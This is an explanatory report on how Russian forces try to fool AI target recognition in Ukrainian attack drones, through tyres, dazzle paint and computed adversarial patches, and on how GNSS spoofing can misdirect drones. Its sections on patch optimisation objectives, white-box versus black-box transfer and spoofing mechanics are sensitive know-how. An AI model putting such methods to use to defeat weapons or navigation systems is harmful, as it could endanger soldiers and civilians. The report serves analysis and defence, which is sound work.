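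The tyres seemed to face a real test on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian bomber bases. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) identified tyres on the wings of many of the targeted aircraft, including an A-50 radar plane. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) used satellite images to count at least six Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers destroyed. Drones reached aircraft with tyres on them, but that alone does not show that the tyres failed.

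But the evidence suggests that people steered most of these drones, and an operator who can see a bomber on video has no reason to be fooled by tyres. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and as many operators, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s Security Service releases new drone footage of attacks* (2025). CEPA, a policy research centre, reported that the operators flew the drones from Ukraine over Russian mobile phone networks, with live video, and found no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final approach. Janes judged that an autopilot could fly the drones to set points near the aircraft, where operators probably took manual control.

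Some drones may have finished the attack without an operator. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* states that some lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI. Accounts of what that AI did vary. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes onboard systems trained on images of bombers to recognise particular points on them, and Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the training images came from old Russian aircraft in museums. Museum aircraft presumably have bare wings, so a bomber covered in tyres would have looked unlike the training images unless the developers allowed for it. But Chatham House also credits the drones' ordinary autopilot with keeping them on course after a signal loss, and an autopilot doesn't need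 to recognise anything to follow a stored route.

The raid shows that tyres offer little protection from a drone with a pilot, but the SBU's video can't show how well they work against software, because a drone that loses its connection normally stops sending pictures too. The clips therefore mostly show flights in which an operator could still see the target, and even then the picture often cuts out on landing, before any explosion. A useful test would compare hits on covered and bare aircraft among only the drones that had lost their signal, but Ukraine has published no such comparison.

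Some observers who studied images of the bases after the raid apparently mistook tyres on intact aircraft for scorch marks, though they were probably not the people Russia meant to deceive.

### Stripes on trucks

On 30 May 2026 the news site Defense Express reported a Russian KamAZ truck painted in black-and-white stripes. Within days, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, had found examples on KamAZ and Ural trucks, some with roughly straight zebra stripes and others with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered most of the truck's outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres.

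Many reports compared the trucks to the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to make it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's range, speed and heading through a periscope. Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* reports Defense Express's objection that image-recognition software doesn't make those measurements. That is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the stripes are useless, because they would work differently, by making a truck look unlike the software's training images.

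Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to counter drones with automatic targeting. One named the Hornet and said its AI helps during the terminal phase. Newdick thought the stripes were more likely to help earlier, while the software is still searching for targets. Once an operator has put a cursor on a striped truck, the software only has to follow it, and strong contrast may even make that easier.

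Specialists found the idea plausible. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, making them unlike the data the classifier was trained on. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, said in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, that a striped truck may match nothing in the training data. Both were reasoning from how classifiers generally work and had not tested the paint against a Ukrainian model. One of the Russian bloggers doubted that it would have any effect on modern software.

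Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the painted stripes would not hinder strikes in any way, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and his claim could be true of drones whose pilots find trucks by eye but wrong about automatic search. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, took the paint more seriously, telling Radio Free Europe that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers were adapting their systems in response. The spokesperson added that a human always authorises strikes.

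Russian truck losses rose after the stripes appeared. Euromaidan Press reported that Clément Molin, who maps the war from published video, counted 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in June, about 20 a day, and 240 in the first week of July, about 34 a day. But Ukraine was also sending more drones, so losses could have risen even if the stripes saved some trucks. Measuring the stripes' effect would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks the drones flew over, and how many of each they hit. No public data separates striped trucks from plain ones, so nobody outside the two armies can say whether the stripes work.

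UNITED24 Media's *Russian military hides supply trucks as civilian vehicles to evade Ukrainian drones* describes Russian supply trucks near occupied Crimea that were disguised as civilian ones soon after the stripes appeared. The stripes may have disappointed the Russians, or different units may just have been trying different things.

Even if the stripes confuse a classifier, a zebra-striped truck on a brown road is much easier for a person to notice than a green one. Newdick concluded that the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera. That is probably too strict, because the Hornet's software can let one operator supervise several drones, and an operator watching several screens may look mainly at the objects the software highlights. The stripes therefore make more sense against a unit that leaves most of the searching to software, though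 they are a bad choice against a pilot who watches one video feed throughout.

Infrared sensors are a more serious problem for this kind of disguise. Marijan and Defense Express both noted that paint does little to hide an engine's heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, was more cautious, saying in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that the result depends on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. White paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green, so stripes might show faintly in a heat image on a sunny day, but they would not hide a warm engine. A drone with only a daylight camera cannot detect that heat.

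The stripes could also become a liability once Ukrainian developers know about them. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so developers could train a model to treat the pattern as a sign of a hostile vehicle. Marijan warned that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Such a model would still rely on a shortcut, and Russian troops could exploit it by painting stripes on a wreck.

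### Repainting and retraining

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, the Russians would change the pattern, and the developers would have to retrain it again. How long a pattern remains useful depends on how quickly each side responds.

Suppose a new paint pattern always fools the classifier until the retrained model reaches the drones, and never does afterwards. If retraining takes two weeks and the Russians repaint every eight weeks, the paint protects their trucks a quarter of the time. If retraining takes six months, the paint always protects them. Moore was warning about the second case when she described developers who spend six months learning to recognise planes under tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on top the next day. She wanted soldiers near the front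 to be able to label new images and retrain a model on them.

As with the radar reflectors, someone first has to notice the change. The striped trucks were so conspicuous that photographs of them reached social media within days, but a subtler pattern could go unnoticed for much longer.

Developers then need training images, which they can get faster by generating some of them. Stein and colleagues used image-editing models to add camouflage to photographs of bare vehicles, then trained their detector on a mixture of real and edited pictures. The detector's mean average precision, the measure used in the radar reflector experiment, rose by 20.1 points for vehicles under foliage and 14.4 points for those under netting. Some versions of the method needed no photographs of camouflaged vehicles, and the researchers generated the pictures on a single graphics card.

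Multispectral camouflage was harder, because general-purpose image models have few examples of it in their training data. The gain was only 4.4 points, even after the researchers adjusted an editing model using 14 pairs of images. Zebra stripes are easy to describe and common in ordinary photographs, so they should be closer to the easy end of this range. However, the experiment used close-up pictures from the ground, whereas a drone has to recognise a small vehicle from above.

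A new model also needs testing before it goes to the front, both on the old green trucks and on civilian vehicles that it might now mistake for targets. In the meantime, a unit whose operators approve each strike can use a lower threshold.

Painting a truck is cheap, but an army has to paint each one, while developers can copy a retrained model to any number of drones. The retrained model can also still recognise vehicles painted in earlier patterns, so each new pattern has to differ from all of them. Newdick left open how hard it would be to keep up with an endless series of patterns. That depends largely on whether a model trained on enough of them learns to disregard paint altogether or just memorises each pattern.

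### The same weakness in every drone

Sending more drones helps much less if they all run the same software, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a threshold of 0.7 caused the software to miss 25 of 100 trucks. Suppose three drones pass over the same truck, each with a 25% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. If they run the same model and receive nearly the same image, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all three miss stays close to 25%.

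Real drones fall between these cases, because each approaches from its own angle and in different light. But a pattern that changes how the truck looks on every side can lower the score from most directions. If the Russians find a pattern that works against one Hornet, it will probably work against every other Hornet with the same software version. Human pilots vary more in eyesight, experience and knowledge of Russian tricks, and a pilot who works out what the stripes are can warn the others by radio.

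Buying drones from several manufacturers helps only if their classifiers have different weaknesses. Two companies that train separate classifiers on the same photographs of green trucks may both produce ones that fail on striped trucks. Different network designs can also share a weakness. Burgert and colleagues found that the MobileNet and EfficientNet families, which include compact networks suited to small processors, still relied heavily on local shape even with modern training. Makers of cheap drones have good reason to choose such compact networks because their drones have little computing power.

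## Do patterns computed to defeat a classifier work in the field?

An army that paints stripes on its trucks is guessing how the enemy's classifier will react. If it has a copy of the classifier, or can build a similar one, it can calculate the reaction instead. A computer produces an adversarial pattern this way, adjusting an image little by little until a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. Most of the evidence that this works comes from tests on stored images. Only a few teams have printed a pattern, put it on or near a vehicle and photographed it from above, and their results conflict.

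### From altered pixels to printed sheets

An attacker uses the same mathematics as training, but adjusts the image instead of the model's weights. For every pixel, the attacker calculates which small change would lower the score.

Each change can be tiny because there are so many pixels. Suppose a classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a score with the formula used earlier for the striped truck. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, since each pixel has one each for red, green and blue. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, each shift takes only 0.001 off z, but together they take off about 3.1. This lowers a truck's z from 2.0 to −1.1 and its score from 0.88 to 0.25. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel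 out, typically changing z by only about 0.06.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make real networks give wrong labels with high confidence, according to Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. An enemy can't alter every pixel of a drone's camera image, so later researchers confined the changes to a printable patch and let the colours inside it change as much as necessary. One team printed a patterned toy turtle that a model labelled a rifle, and another made a cardboard patch that hid the person holding it from a detector.

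*Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) applied the idea to large military equipment seen from a drone. A patch covering a small part of an object could stop the detector from finding the object at all. But Du and colleagues point out that the team tested its patches only on stored images.

### What the computer tries to minimise

A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box an objectness score, which estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the box contains an object at all. Du and colleagues computed patterns that would lower this score for cars. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used the same objective, which in simplified form is:

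L(P) = average of S(P) + δ × NPS(P) + γ × TV(P)

P is the pattern, and the computer keeps changing it to make L as small as possible.

S(P) is the highest objectness score the detector assigns to any box in an image containing the pattern. If this score is below the threshold, the detector reports nothing.

The average runs over many photographs, and the computer also varies the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast in them because an attacker can't choose how the camera will see it. This makes the pattern weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much weaker in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using simulated aerial images. Their target was a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. When they computed a separate pattern for each of 24 images, the attack succeeded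 in all 24. A single pattern for every vehicle succeeded in 58% of the images, and a printable version in 42%.

The non-printability score (NPS) is the sum, over every point in the pattern, of the distance between the colour there and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Printers reproduce colours much less well than screens do. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than those requested.

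TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring points. It penalises speckled detail, which is hard to print faithfully and too fine for a distant camera to resolve. δ and γ weight the two penalties. Too much or too little smoothing makes the pattern less effective. When Woo and Lee laid a pattern around cars in stored images, the cars' scores fell by an average of 33% with no smoothness penalty, 81% with a moderate one and 47% with the heaviest.

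A pattern that works well on average can still fail completely in some conditions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, made this criticism of earlier work on patterned paint for whole cars, designed to fool the detectors in self-driving vehicles. They used more realistic simulations and concentrated on improving the pattern at the combinations of angle, distance and light where it worked worst. The resulting paint lowered the detectors' average precision by about 6% more than the best rival method. The criticism is especially relevant to weapons, because a drone flying towards a truck sees it at many distances during one approach.

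### How much does the attacker need to know?

In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the pattern with full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model and has to compute the pattern on a substitute and hope it also works on the real one. When it does, researchers say the attack transfers.

Zhang and colleagues, the RAND team that tested radar reflectors, measured in 2022 how much this knowledge was worth. They trained a simple classifier to sort small photographs into ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. It was right 73% of the time. They then altered the photographs with five levels of knowledge about the classifier:

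| What the attacker knew | Accuracy on altered photographs |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training images and network design | 10% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

The white-box attack left the classifier slightly less accurate than random guessing, which would have scored 10%. Keeping the model secret barely helped, as a black-box attack, made with no knowledge of the model, still cut its accuracy by 55 percentage points. But the test favoured the attacker because it allowed changes to every pixel, which is impossible with a real camera. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the photographs were so uniform that any substitute model would closely resemble the original. The black-box attack became only slightly weaker when they blurred the images used to train the substitute.

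Patches transfer less dependably between models. Du and colleagues note that patches made for YOLOv2, a widely used detector, did not work well against its successor, YOLOv3. Shrestha and colleagues computed a pattern partly against a small segmentation model and compared it with an ordinary design of the same size. The computed pattern defeated the model on 13% more of the vehicles than the ordinary design did, but on a larger model from the same family the advantage was under 2%. However, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World* that patterns placed around a target transfer well between various aerial detectors. Neither an army using a pattern nor the drones' owners could therefore be sure whether a software update would defeat it.

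A white-box attack may be easier against cheap attack drones than against most military systems. The model is on board, so the enemy may be able to recover it from a drone that crashes without exploding. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart Russian V2U drones to study their components. Encryption could protect the weights, but the makers of these drones do not disclose whether they use it.

### A jeep in the Mojave Desert

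RAND's researchers next tried printed patterns on a real vehicle. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The team trained versions of one detector on three collections of overhead images, ranging from satellite pictures to drone photographs of a Humvee, and used full knowledge of each version to compute patterns against it.

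They first inserted the patterns into stored images. The larger patterns cut mean average precision from 45% to zero for a detector trained on aerial photographs of cars, and from 71% to 2% for the Humvee detector. Zhang and colleagues summarised these results as detection rates falling to nearly zero.

For the Humvee detector, that summary is misleading. Its average recall, the share of real vehicles it found, fell only from 77% to 73%. Its precision collapsed because the pattern made it report vehicles that did not exist. The car detector's recall fell almost to zero, so the pattern did hide vehicles from that detector.

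For the outdoor test, the team fixed printed sheets about 1.2 m square to a Jeep Wrangler and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 video sequences of the jeep, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). Zhang and colleagues report that the patterns stopped the detectors from locating the jeep correctly at low altitude but had no effect above about 100 feet (30 m). But Hartnett and colleagues write of the same experiment that they could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended".

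The two accounts may differ only in how they define success. In Zhang and colleagues' low-altitude example, the detector marked the jeep as two objects instead of one. That is an error, but it wouldn't save the jeep, because a drone would still have something to aim at.

Size probably explains most of the failure. Each pixel in the satellite pictures covered 30 cm of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide spanned 48 m. Printed on paper, it was 1.2 m across, about 40 times smaller. When Hartnett and colleagues tested stored images, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel the effect. They had computed only one of their patterns to tolerate changes in size, and it did no better outdoors.

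Printing did not ruin the patterns. When the team photographed the sheets close up with mobile phones, the detector again reported many objects that weren't there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pattern computed for one scale fails at another, but weaker evidence that a pattern would fail if it were computed for the size and distance at which a camera will see it.

### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

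Du and colleagues ran a test close to that second one and got much stronger results. They photographed a street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They computed patterns for those two places, at roughly the size the printed sheets would have in the images. One design lay flat on a car's roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park inside it.

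The table gives the average fall in objectness score for the street. The outdoor ranges cover different cars and light conditions and, for the roof sheets, both moving and stationary cars.

| Pattern | Inserted into stored images | Printed and filmed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Computed, on the roof | 71% | 66–80% |
| Computed, around the car | 81% | 25–57% |
| Random, on the roof | 29% | Not tested |
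| Random, around the car | 22% | Not tested |

The strips worked better than the roof sheets on the computer but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee repeated the computer part in 2026 and again found that the strips lowered scores the most, by 86% compared with 73% for the roof pattern. They suggest that a roof sheet stays in the same position relative to the car, whereas a small error in laying out the strips, or a change in viewing angle, alters how they line up. All the outdoor figures in their paper are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom the table credits, so it is not a second field test.

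In the car park, patterns on the roofs of two cars cut their scores from above 0.9 to 0.32 and 0.40, which would hide them at most detection thresholds. But the effect varied a great deal. The score of a white car in the same car park fell by only about 25%. A car that started at 0.9 would still score about 0.68 after a fall of that size, well above a threshold of 0.5.

The attackers also had advantages that an army would rarely have. They knew the detector's weights and had photographed the places where they would use the patterns. They did not film cars carrying random printed patterns, so some of the outdoor effect may have come simply from covering the roof. Woo and Lee's results on stored images suggest that this matters. A random pattern on the roof cut the detector's mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and a computed one cut it to 6%, so the random pattern achieved nearly three-quarters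 of the computed pattern's reduction.

### Patterns against ordinary stickers of the same size

Shrestha and colleagues centred their September 2026 study on comparing computed patterns with ordinary cargo markings of the same size. They simulated aerial pictures of vehicles from roughly 20 to 60 m up, with a computed pattern 2 m square on each vehicle's roof or other flat top surface, then repeated each test with a cargo marking instead. The difference between the two results is the net effect of the computed design.

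Four detectors missed 3–7% of vehicles carrying the computed pattern and 1–5% of those carrying the ordinary marking. The computed pattern raised the miss rate over the ordinary marking by at most 2.6 percentage points, and by at most 1.9 points for RetinaNet, the only detector whose weights the attackers had used. Reporting only the misses with the computed pattern would have overstated its effect, because the ordinary marking also causes some misses.

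Segmentation models were more vulnerable, at least at short range. From nearly overhead, the pattern succeeded against SegFormer-B0 69% of the time at 19–30 m, but only 18% at 30–40 m, 7% at 40–50 m and under 4% at 50–63 m. The highest net effect of all, nearly 60 points, was against a different segmentation model, which found only 27% of the vehicles even without a pattern.

Success also depended on the viewing angle. Averaged over all heights, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of straight overhead to zero when it was more than 60 degrees from overhead. A drone that approaches a truck at a shallow angle sees mainly its sides and front, so a pattern on the roof would do little. An army could cover the sides too, but it would then have to compute a pattern that works on several surfaces at once.

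The distance effect occurs because a pattern covers fewer pixels when seen from farther away. In the simulated camera, a 2 m pattern is about 71 pixels wide from 20 m and 24 pixels wide from 60 m. From 500 m it would be fewer than three pixels wide, and its computed detail would blur into a patch of colour.

The team then printed the pattern, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without it. They scaled the distances to match real heights, and 21 pairs of photographs fell within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the pattern. The attack's true success rate could still be as high as 13%, because a pattern that worked 13% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 21 times in a row. The success rate in simulation was 12%, so the experiment was too small to show whether printing had weakened the pattern. The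 researchers excluded one successful attack from the calculation because it was at a shorter distance than any in the simulation. They warn that the 13% limit does not apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

These results are hard to compare directly with those of Du and colleagues, who measured how far detection scores fell. Shrestha and colleagues counted how many vehicles the models stopped detecting, and a vehicle's score may fall a long way and still be above the detection threshold. Du and colleagues also fitted each pattern to one detector and one place, whereas Shrestha and colleagues tested a single pattern on different vehicles, from different heights and against two models at once. An army painting trucks faces something more like the second task, although Shrestha and colleagues used simulated pictures of only three test vehicles. Together, the two studies suggest that a printed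 pattern can lower a detector's confidence when the attacker knows the model and the viewing conditions, and that the effect may largely disappear when either changes.

A computed pattern can itself be conspicuous. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) tested 24 patterns and found that most of them significantly reduced detection of cars, vans, trucks and buses. But a second model, trained to look for the patterns, detected most of them more easily than a detector found the vehicles. It mostly missed two black-and-white patterns because they looked unlike its training examples.

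### Does RAND's reassurance apply to attack drones?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns designed to hide objects are less of a risk to American military systems than academic research implies. They considered surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and up to 250 km from the target. They estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which is too large for a moving truck. An attack drone, however, flies right up to its target, so even a small sheet fills much of the picture by the end of the flight.

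Their imagined system also had more information than a cheap drone does. It combined camera images with radar and intercepted communications, and people reviewed its detections before anyone acted on them. A pattern printed in ink does not affect radar. But many attack drones have only a camera, and when a drone operates unsupervised, nobody reviews its detections.

The lack of a human reviewer matters most for patterns that create false targets. An operator would quickly dismiss a patterned sheet in a field, but an unsupervised drone might dive at it. The RAND study left decoys for later work. In the tests by Hartnett and colleagues, making the detector report objects that weren't there was the easiest effect to achieve with the patterns, both in stored images and in close-up phone pictures. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* proposed testing whether a simple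 pattern in an empty field could make a model report a full car park, but gave no results.

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a computed pattern, even one that works, is worth the trouble only if it beats simpler methods. A decoy such as a plywood howitzer can deceive both people and software without depending on a particular recognition model. A printed sheet would at least be cheap and easy to carry. For hiding a vehicle, the simpler method is camouflage netting, which also works on both people and software.

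### The last 30 metres

Zhang and colleagues at RAND also argued that good software could follow a moving vehicle even if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still be right once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they considered enough.

In a note to their report, they acknowledge that this calculation treats the frames as independent. Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the truck from almost the same angle, in the same light and at almost the same size. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so correctly classified frames would tend to come in clusters, with long gaps between them.

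A surveillance aircraft can keep watching until the pattern fails, but a diving drone has little time. Suppose a drone closes on a truck at 30 m a second and its camera can make out the pattern only within 30 m, about the limit in the jeep test. At 30 frames a second, the software gets 30 frames before impact. If the pattern works in 99% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it works in all 30 is 0.99^30, or about 74%. The software therefore has only about a 26% chance of recognising the truck in at least one frame.

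The next table extends the example to weaker patterns and to frames that are not independent. In the middle column, the frames come in five groups of six, and the pattern either works on all six frames in a group or fails on all six.

| Share of frames in which the pattern works | Chance of a correct frame, all 30 independent | Chance of a correct frame, groups of six | Chance of a correct frame, all 30 alike |
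|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 96% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 97% | 50% |

The 99% figure was deliberately generous, and no printed pattern described here came close to it in tests from the air. If a pattern works half the time, the software would almost certainly classify at least one frame correctly, unless the errors were very strongly linked from frame to frame. But a developer who wants to prevent false attacks may require the software to recognise the target in several frames in a row, which would make it easier for a pattern to work.

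The drone in this example has probably chosen its target long before the last second. At 30 m a second, a drone that locks on from 300 m flies for nine seconds before its camera can make out the pattern. If it locks on from a kilometre, the usual recognition range according to CSIS, it flies for more than half a minute. When the software classifies the truck, the pattern is still a coloured blur on a vehicle with an otherwise normal outline. After lock-on, the pattern would usually have to disrupt tracking rather than classification. Woo and Lee cite a 2024 study of printable patterns designed to do this, though the target was software that tracks several objects at once rather than a weapon.

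To prevent lock-on, a pattern has to be legible to the weapon's camera when recognition happens, which depends more on how many pixels the pattern covers than on its distance. A long lens that makes a truck recognisable at a kilometre also enlarges the pattern on it, so the 30 m limit from the jeep test is not a general rule. However, a truck's outline usually survives with fewer pixels than a pattern's fine detail, so the weapon may recognise the truck before the pattern is legible. A coarser pattern spread over the whole vehicle would be legible from further away, but it would have fewer details to adjust when computing a design that defeats the classifier.

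Patterns have a better chance when the truck first comes into the drone's view at close range, for example as the drone clears a row of trees. They could also work if the software checks the target again during the dive, a step developers might add so that the drone can abort when it has locked on to the wrong thing. By then the pattern is large and sharp in the picture, and if it lowers the software's confidence that the target is a truck, the drone may abort an attack on a real target.

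## What happens when a weapon is given a false position?

A false position can make a weapon strike the wrong object even if its classifier works perfectly. Decoys, paint and printed patterns change what the weapon's sensors record near the target. Counterfeit navigation signals affect the weapon while it is still on its way, changing which area it searches.

### How a receiver works out where it is

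GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts are global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its location. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies this by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 m.

A small receiver's clock isn't accurate enough for this, so the receiver has to calculate its own clock error along with its position. That makes four unknowns (latitude, longitude, height and clock error), which is why it needs at least four satellites. For each one,

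measured distance = true distance + c × b

where c is the speed of light and b is the clock error, which is the same for every satellite.

A simplified case shows how counterfeit signals shift the result. Put the receiver on a straight line between two transmitters that are a distance D apart. If the signals from the left and right transmitters seem to take times t₁ and t₂ to arrive, the receiver's distance from the left one is

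x = (D + c × (t₁ − t₂)) / 2

and the clock error cancels out. Suppose counterfeit signals make t₁ longer by 10 millionths of a second and t₂ shorter by the same amount. The calculated position then moves 3 km to the right. If both times grow by 10 millionths of a second, the position stays the same and only the receiver's clock goes wrong. A spoofer therefore has to send a set of signals whose timings all fit one false position.

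The satellite signal is very weak when it reaches the ground, according to *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* from Traficom, the Finnish communications regulator, so a ground transmitter can overpower it. Civil GPS also has no authentication, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, so an ordinary receiver can't check who sent a signal.

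Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver usually reports no position, and the weapon's software can switch to other sensors or end the mission. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal, though a sudden jump of several kilometres can reveal crude spoofing. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a subtler attack, in which the counterfeit signals at first match the genuine ones at the drone's location and then slowly drift away from them.

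### A search box three kilometres off

An autopilot steers until the calculated position matches the planned one, so the drone moves in the opposite direction to the error. If the receiver places the drone 3 km too far east, the drone ends up 3 km west of where it should be.

Suppose an army authorises a drone to attack military trucks inside a 4 km by 4 km box. The box contains 16 military trucks, spread evenly, and no civilian trucks. Just west of the box are 12 civilian trucks of the same model, since armies and building firms often buy the same vehicles. The software accepts 75% of trucks of this model, the same share as in the earlier example with a threshold of 0.7. These numbers are invented too.

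| | Planned box | Box displaced 3 km west |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised ground searched | 16 km² | 4 km² |
| Military trucks in the area | 16 | 4 |
| Civilian trucks in the area | 0 | 12 |
| Military trucks accepted as targets | 12 | 3 |
| Civilian trucks accepted as targets | 0 | 9 |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 0% | 75% |

The classifier recognises this model of truck equally well in both columns. The planners relied on location to separate military trucks from civilian ones, and the spoofer gave the weapon a false position. Raising the classifier's threshold would not help, because it would reject both kinds of truck in the same proportion.

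Geographic limits move with the box. If the software forbids attacks within 500 m of a hospital, the forbidden circle also shifts 3 km west and no longer covers the hospital. The software can't find the error by comparing the box with the circle, because both have moved by the same amount. A receiver also takes the time from the satellites, so a spoofer may be able to disrupt a limit on how long the weapon can search.

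Onboard target recognition makes small position errors less harmful and large ones more harmful. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates will probably miss a truck if its position is wrong by 200 m, while one that searches with a camera can still find it. If the error is 3 km, the fixed-coordinate drone will often hit an empty field, but the searching drone keeps looking for something that matches its target. Once the searching drone has locked on, it steers by the camera image, so a false position matters much less.

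### The University of Texas experiments

The best public evidence that spoofing can take over a drone comes from a test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. At the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys spoofed its own Hornet Mini, an unmodified civilian drone about 1.5 m long. It is a different aircraft from the Hornet that Ukraine uses.

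The drone hovered about 18 m above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 m away. The counterfeit signals immediately captured the drone's GPS receiver. When the team made the receiver indicate a false movement, the autopilot compensated by flying the other way.

The drone also carried an altimeter, a magnetic compass and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but they did not prevent the capture. The navigation software took its height readings from the altimeter instead of GPS, but it still used GPS vertical speed to predict the next height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter. The team forced the drone downwards by making it appear to rise. An extra sensor therefore offers limited protection if the software combines its readings with false ones.

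University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the test as the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing. The test doesn't show that an army could do the same to a fast attack drone many kilometres away. The team knew where its drone was, and Shepard and colleagues stress that precise control requires knowing the drone's true location to within metres at every moment and predicting how its autopilot will react. Causing a crash is much easier. During the test, a safety pilot stood by because the autopilot couldn't hold the drone in place once the team had captured its receiver.

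### Iran's captured drone

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a stealthy American surveillance drone that the CIA had been operating near the Afghan border. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's communications link, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied on GPS. According to the engineer, Iran then sent false coordinates so that the drone would land in Iran as if it were returning to its base in Afghanistan.

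Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable. The drone should have used encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that if the drone's software fell back on civil GPS when it lost the military signals, Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones. American engineers also objected that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors and did not depend on GPS.

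The cause of the loss remains unknown. American officials acknowledged losing control of the drone but said they had no sign that hostile fire had brought it down. Its good condition makes a controlled landing plausible, though some officials said that it had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled it. The 2012 experiment made spoofing a drone more credible in general, but it used a civilian drone and does not show how the RQ-170 chose between its sensors.

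### Spoofing in Russia's war against Ukraine

Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russia's Shahed-type attack drones, which navigate by satellite and inertial sensors. The Ukrainian air force's tallies include many drones that disappeared without being shot down. Spoofing can cause such losses, but so can jamming and mechanical faults, and Russia also launches unarmed decoy drones, which may run out of fuel. The tallies therefore can't show how often spoofing works. Claims that false signals have diverted Russian Kinzhal missiles come from the Ukrainian electronic warfare crews themselves.

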